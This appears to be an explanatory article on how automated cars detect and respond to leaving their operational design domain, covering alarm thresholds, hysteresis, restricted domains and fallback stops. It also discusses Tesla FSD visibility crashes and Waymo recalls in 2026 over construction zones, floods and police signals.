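The warning a car needs depends on whether it is approaching a fixed place or the weather is changing around it. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 150 m in five seconds, so a five-second warning is just enough for it to stop before a fixed point such as the end of the motorway. To stop before fog thickens all around it, the car needs 8.5 seconds' warning, because that is how long the stop takes. With only five seconds' warning, it is still moving at 14 m/s when the fog thickens and needs another 24.5 m to stop, which is no problem if visibility has only just fallen below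 150 m.

### Choosing the thresholds

Ríos Insua and colleagues take their thresholds as given and leave it to later work to optimise them. Decision theory offers a simple starting point. Let M be the cost of a missed exit and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means when

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed exit is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop as soon as q exceeds 1%. In the visibility example, this happens at about 230 m, which is well within the car's ODD. A threshold of 10% lets the car continue down to 194 m, and 30% down to 168 m, but both lead to more missed exits. A more accurate sensor would improve the tradeoff between missed exits and unnecessary stops at any threshold.

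Two thresholds also make sense under the formula. Alerting the driver or easing off the accelerator does little harm if the alarm is false, so the car can do it at a low probability of an exit. Stopping on a motorway is disruptive and risky, so it should require a higher probability.

Responding to an alarm has its own dangers, so more alarms do not always make a car safer. Ríos Insua and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips on a straight road with rocks and puddles, where the driver was sometimes distracted. At first the software considered handing control to the driver when the probability of a puddle a few positions ahead exceeded 25%, or the probability of a rock exceeded 15%. It took control back when the probability that the driver was distracted exceeded 75%. Every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. They then raised the limits to 30% for puddles and 25% for rocks,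 and lowered the limit for distraction to 50%. Skids and crashes became substantially rarer because the driver spent less time driving.

Since all three numbers changed in the same run, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The simulated car also detected rocks perfectly up to three positions ahead, so the result concerns inattentive people. A car whose perception fails near the boundary might do better with earlier handovers.

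Test results can make warnings more accurate. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses a probabilistic model to combine the failure rates that developers measured in known conditions with what the car observes. Suppose a certain lane-marking reading is five times as likely when perception is failing as when it is working. The reading raises the probability of failure to about 5% in conditions where tests found failures 1% of the time, but to about 36% where they found failures 10% of the time, which may justify stopping the car.

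### Persistence rules

Suppose visibility hovers around the limit and the monitor receives readings of 155, 146, 153, 148 and 156 m, ten seconds apart. A monitor with one fixed limit would switch between "inside" and "outside" at every reading. The car would begin to stop, speed up and begin to stop again, and drivers behind it could not predict what it would do next. Brettin and colleagues expect such rapid switching wherever an ODD has a sharp limit, such as 90% humidity, and conditions stay close to it. They leave the analysis to future research and point to control engineering.

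The usual remedy there is hysteresis, which means using different limits for leaving and re-entering a state. The monitor could return "outside" as soon as visibility falls below 150 m, and "inside" again only after visibility has stayed above 180 m for a minute. With the readings above, the car would leave its ODD once, at 146 m, and stay out.

The car should wait before resuming automated driving, rather than before responding to an exit. Waiting a minute to resume is merely inconvenient, but the car travels 30 m for every second it waits before responding to an exit. If designers want two seconds of bad readings before the car reacts, it must detect the fog from 144 m away instead of 84 m. SAE International's motorway feature can wait through a short gap in the lane lines only because it has other clues to where the lane runs.

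Ríos Insua and colleagues apply the strictest rule to their emergency mode. Once this mode begins, it continues until the car has stopped, even if conditions improve. The driver can ask for another mode only after that, and the software first checks the ODD and the driver's state.

### Restricted operational domains

A sensor can also degrade in fine weather. The car is then still within its written ODD but can no longer handle everything the ODD allows. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), Colwell proposed that the software keep its own copy of the ODD and shrink it to match whatever still works, producing a restricted operational domain (ROD). Colwell implemented the idea as a proof of concept at the University of Waterloo.

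Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe its four components. Suppose that mud hits the motorway car's lidar and cuts its reliable range from 200 m to 90 m, and that the car depends on the lidar to detect obstacles:

1. A health monitor finds that echoes from road signs are weaker than they should be, and outputs the new range of 90 m.
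2. The ROD manager converts this into a restriction. Solving v + v²/8 = 90 gives a maximum speed of 23.1 m/s.
3. The ROD monitor compares the restriction with the present situation. The car is driving at 30 m/s, so it is outside the restricted domain, although it is still inside the ODD.
4. The system supervisor selects a response, which here is to slow down to 23.1 m/s and drive on.

Slowing down takes 2.7 seconds and 76 m. During that time the car is going too fast for its lidar and has to rely on the lane it checked before the mud arrived.

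The symbol's meaning must also change, from "clear for 150 m" to "clear for 90 m". Engineers can prove once, for every range r, that a car can stop in time if its lane is clear for r metres and it keeps v + v²/8 below r. But r now comes from the health monitor, so the proof also depends on the monitor. If the monitor reported a range of 120 m when the true range was 90 m, the car could drive at 27.2 m/s. If a stationary lorry then appeared 90 m ahead, the car would hit it at about 56 km/h.

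The domain can usefully shrink only so far. With a lidar range of 30 m, the permitted speed is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. A car that slow is a hazard on a motorway, so the supervisor should take it off the road instead.

Restrictions can also apply to manoeuvres. Nolte and colleagues imagine an automated car approaching a junction, unable to perceive anything behind it. The fault hardly matters if the car only has to go straight on, but the car should not change lanes. They want the planner to use this kind of information directly and choose among actions that both the surroundings and the car's condition allow. Such planning can take seconds, so they expect critical faults may need a separate fallback that reacts much faster.

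### What each response still needs

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) divides the possible responses into continuing to drive in a degraded mode and moving to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) likewise argues against treating a faulty vehicle as simply working or not working. A car that can no longer finish its trip may well still perceive enough to stop safely.

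| Response | Symbols the car still needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and drive on | All the usual ones, over a shorter distance | Until conditions improve |
| Hand over to the driver | All the usual ones at the present speed, and "driver attentive" | Until the driver has control |
| Ask a remote operator | "Connection good", and those for a stop if the connection fails | The whole remote drive |
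| Stop in the lane | Lane edges, "lane clear", distance of the vehicle behind | 8.5 seconds from 30 m/s |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | The same, and "shoulder clear" and "gap in the next lane" | Somewhat longer |

Slowing down lets the trip continue, but it depends on nearly every symbol staying true indefinitely. It helps when perception range shrinks but does little when the network fails to recognise what is in front of it.

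**Handing over to a driver** demands a lot from the car's perception for a short time. If the car gives the driver ten seconds, it travels 300 m at full speed, and if the driver doesn't respond, it needs another 142.5 m to stop. The car must start the handover about 440 m before the boundary, which is possible at the end of a motorway but not when it detects fog 84 m ahead. Guo adds that passengers may be unable or unwilling to drive, and that future cars may have no driver's seat.

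A remote operator can interpret a scene that the cameras show clearly but the software doesn't understand, such as a police officer's gestures or a row of cones. In fog, the operator is limited by the same grey camera picture. If the operator only gives advice, the car's software still steers and brakes, so it needs to perceive the road well enough to do both. It needs less perception if the operator takes over the steering and braking remotely.

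Brettin and colleagues consider what happens if the connection fails while an operator is guiding a car through roadworks outside its ODD. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system has to stop it in conditions the system wasn't designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. Remote operators could then extend the ODD only to conditions in which the car can stop by itself, a smaller extension than some developers hope for.

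**Stopping in the lane** needs the fewest symbols, but it still needs some, because a vehicle behind can make it unsafe. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They judged this unsafe because a rear-end collision was likely even at the deceleration of a normal human driver. On a motorway, if two cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, but the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap between them shrinks by 45 m. Many drivers follow more closely than that. **Pulling over** avoids this problem but needs a view of the shoulder and of the traffic alongside.

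The stop needs only a few symbols, so engineers can use a simpler source for them. Brettin and colleagues favour a dedicated system for the minimal risk manoeuvre. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* presents a research car with a secondary channel that contains no machine learning. The channel divides the road into a grid and uses lidar to mark the occupied cells. Such a grid can't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, so a car that relied on it for whole trips would brake for rubbish, but the distinction matters much less when the car is already stopping.

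## What exits on public roads have shown

In 2026, automated cars on American roads missed some conditions they should have recognised, kept driving despite recognising others, and sometimes caused trouble by stopping. Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose Level 4 cars drive with nobody at the wheel. The rest involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises.

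It is often unclear whether the company had ruled out a condition beforehand, so calling a case an ODD exit can be an interpretation made after something went wrong.

### Tesla's degraded cameras

FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also developed software to detect when the camera picture had degraded. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times and, at Level 2, has to monitor the ODD's limits. But a driver looking through the windscreen can't easily tell what the cameras are missing, and so depends on this software for a warning.

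The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has been investigating the software since October 2024, starting with four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, when it moved the case to a second stage, an engineering analysis, it had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

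In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. At 30 m/s, an alert two seconds before impact leaves 60 m to stop, but the motorway car needs 105 m even when it brakes hard. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

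A monitor that shares its cameras with the perception it checks could be expected to fail this way. However, the crashes are a biased sample, because when the software warns a driver in time and the driver brakes, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to review. The nine cases show that both failures can occur together, but not how often the software misses a degraded picture.

Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA also suspects that it doesn't know of every crash, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented the company from identifying such crashes uniformly.

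In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) put 24 requests to Tesla. In one, NHTSA asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. In others, it asked how long after an obstruction first comes into view the system recognises it, and how long the system then takes to issue the alert and to disengage. With these intervals, NHTSA could work out how far a car travels before its driver learns of the problem.

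NHTSA also asks about the training data and error counts of two versions of the detection software, and requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the monitor detects the degradation in time, a driver who doesn't notice the alert can't act on it.

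Tesla had not publicly said that fog or glare was outside FSD's ODD. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" and an Elon Musk post saying that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether these statements are accurate. By SAE International's definitions, a Level 2 feature has an ODD whether or not its maker advertises one, but describing these crashes as ODD exits is an interpretation. Tesla's answers would provide some of the limits it has not made public.

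Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The engineering analysis was still open when NHTSA sent the letter, and the agency had raised concerns about the system but had not yet found the cars defective.

### Closed freeway lanes

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it owns every affected car and can fix them all with a software change. Waymo filed one in June 2026 because its cars had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. The amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two different failures.

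In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. The road authority had planned these zones, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from the one beside it. According to the filing, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The filing does not give the number of cars that failed in each way.

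For a verifier, the two causes need different repairs. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, a symbol such as "lane closed" is missing and perception has to improve. If the car recognises the zone but gives more weight to avoiding something else, the symbol is correct and the error is in the rules for using it. A better ODD monitor would not help with the second problem unless its alarm took priority over the competing rule.

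Waymo's remedy addressed both. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and to let remote staff help more after a car entered one. The company described the matter as "an area of improvement" in a statement quoted in ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

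The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the same week, another appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol "traffic break" on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

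The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to the broadcaster KQED, reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It said Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. The current restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

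Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate its performance. The company had offered freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

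Another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, followed on 20 November. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that 11 entries into closed freeway lanes led to the recall. The filing contained no final fix, so the cars had to stay off freeways for the time being.

The June filing treats driving at speed through a construction zone as a defect, but does not describe such zones as outside the system's scope of operation, so calling entry into them an ODD exit is an interpretation. The DMV's order is clearer. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wrote the restriction into Waymo's deployment permit, which puts every freeway in the state outside the permitted domain. A car can check whether it is on a freeway with a map and a satellite position, but to detect a closed lane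 it may have to recognise a row of cones at night.

### Police who override the road

Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a traffic break as one or more patrol cars turning on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while workers clear debris or an accident further on. A traffic break has no cones or signs, does not appear on any map, and may be over within minutes. The Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to drive past one.

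A video of the attempt cannot show what failed. The car may not have recognised the patrol car as an emergency vehicle, or it may have recognised it but treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake. Most human drivers would stay behind the flashing lights even if they had never encountered a traffic break, as Hogan did the first time.

Waymo issued a second recall on the same day in November, covering the same 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car has to recognise a raised hand once to stop, but to stay stopped it also has to retain the instruction after the officer lowers the arm or turns to face the other road.

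Hogan asks what happens if the car loses sight of the person directing traffic. If a symbol such as "officer signals stop" becomes false whenever the officer is out of view, the car may drive off when a bus passes between them. Designers could keep the symbol true until the car detects a clear signal to go, much as a monitor can be set to return "inside" only after a full minute of good visibility. But the car would then sometimes wait for an officer who has already left.

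The conditions Waymo had publicly excluded did not include the police signals or the traffic break. The company recalled the cars because they mishandled the signals, which suggests that it expected the cars to handle them correctly.

### Flood water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected the water, classed it as potentially impassable, slowed down, and drove into it.

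According to Waymo's recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water on faster roads. This defect could lead to loss of control. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

Perception worked fairly well here, since the car had evidence of the hazard before reaching it. But water is hard to judge because a camera or lidar mostly measures the surface, while the danger depends on the depth and current. "Potentially untraversable" is a sensible output when the depth is unknown, but the designers still have to decide how the car should respond. Slowing down gives it time to take more measurements, but if those don't show whether the water is passable, the car has to stop or turn round.

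At 40 mph (about 17.9 m/s), a car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 17.9 + 17.9²/8 ≈ 58 m to stop. The filing does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, and the space for the cause is blank, so it is unclear whether the software decided against stopping or kept postponing the decision until the car was in the water.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later. As an interim remedy, the company used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude from the system's "approved scope of operation" more of the conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

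The new limits moved part of the judgement from the car's perception to information that Waymo could obtain beforehand. Previously, the car had to decide whether it could cross water once it saw it. Under the new limits, Waymo could keep the car off a road at risk of flooding when heavy rain was likely, before any water was visible. The rain forecast is an independent channel because glare on a camera does not make it wrong.

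But the forecast only gives the chance of a flood, while the car has to detect whether this lane is under water now. Suppose a road floods in one of every 20 heavy storms. A rule that closes it in all of them prevents 19 storms' worth of safe trips to avoid one flood. The rule also does nothing about a burst water main on a dry day, when the car would still depend on its own response to the water. The interim remedy had not repaired that response.

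Saying that the road was outside the ODD when the car reached it is an interpretation, because Waymo's exclusion of these conditions is on record only from 20 April, after the incident. The filing refers to "additional" operating conditions, which implies that the scope already had some limits of this kind, but it does not list them.

Waymo was still working on the permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA required the company to describe the fix in an amended report. Waymo told the press that it would add more software safeguards and was refining its operations during intense rain.

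### Stops that caused trouble

A car that stops at every puddle would also be useless in the rain. In early May, a Waymo car stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. The stop was a false alarm if the car could have crossed safely, but the water may have been deeper in its lane.

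A more serious case occurred in San Francisco on 18 November, when a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street and water spouted from the manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable. The San Antonio car should also have stopped before the water, but this car stopped where it made the flood more disruptive for the traffic behind it.

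*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not find a way through flooded streets. Waymo paused its service at around 11 am. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced the number of cars on the road.

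The usual way to decide when a car should stop is to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed exit for that car alone. In a fleet, the harm from a stop also depends on how many other cars are stopping. Twenty stationary robotaxis in the same district can close it to ambulances, while a single one is only a nuisance. Because the cars run similar software and drive in the same storm, many are likely to stop at once. A threshold that is right for one car can therefore be too cautious for a hundred, unless the operator removes most of them from the streets first.

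The following week, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service from 4 am on Monday 23 November because forecasters expected heavy storms and high tides, as The San Francisco Focal's *Waymo Halts San Francisco Robotaxi Service as Powerful Storms, King Tides Approach* (2026) reported. Because no car was carrying passengers that day, none had to recognise water.

The restrictions that followed these cases used information available before a trip, and all of them covered far more than the hazard itself:

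| Hazard | What became off limits | Information needed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast road | Fast roads when and where floods are likely | Weather data and maps | Trips on roads that stay dry |
| Closed freeway lanes | All freeways | Map and position | Every freeway trip |
| Flooded city streets | The whole San Francisco service | Storm and tide forecast | Every trip in the city |

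The restriction on fast roads did not cover the trouble on Oak Street, which is a city street. The reports don't indicate that Waymo had excluded flooded city streets before the storm. Waymo withdrew service from the whole area once cars were stuck, so here too the formal limit came after the event.

Cars can also disrupt traffic in conditions they are designed to handle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars blocked some of the junctions. The company later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm the decision. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and the cars waited in the road.

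Dark signals were therefore inside the ODD as Waymo described it. The weak point was the number of people available to answer, which a single car cannot observe. An ODD that relied on remote confirmation would need another condition, such as "an answer arrives within ten seconds", and the car would need a response for when no answer arrives in time.

### Counting the exits that went well

Waymo also reported that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Figures on successes are rare. The federal order that requires manufacturers to report to NHTSA covers crashes, so there is no public record when a car detects fog, pulls over and waits. When a robotaxi drives into a flood or a construction site, the public can read a recall report and often watch a video.

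Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be one failure in ten if Waymo's cars had met 110 closures, and one in 10,000 if they had met 110,000. A few cases are enough to show that a failure is possible. The November entries show that the June remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it made entries rarer.

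Even the number of failures is less informative than it looks. The June filing describes 13 entries into construction zones, 12 of them on two days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they pass the same badly recognised signs, so seven entries in one day may provide little more evidence about the software than one would.

The same caution applies to the 7,000 signals. If the crossings had been independent and none had gone wrong, a standard rule of thumb would put the failure rate below 3/7,000, or about one in 2,300, with 95% confidence. But the crossings took place in one city on one day, and Waymo judged which ones were successful. The figure also leaves out the junctions where the cars stopped and waited, which would have to be included to estimate how well they handled the power cut.
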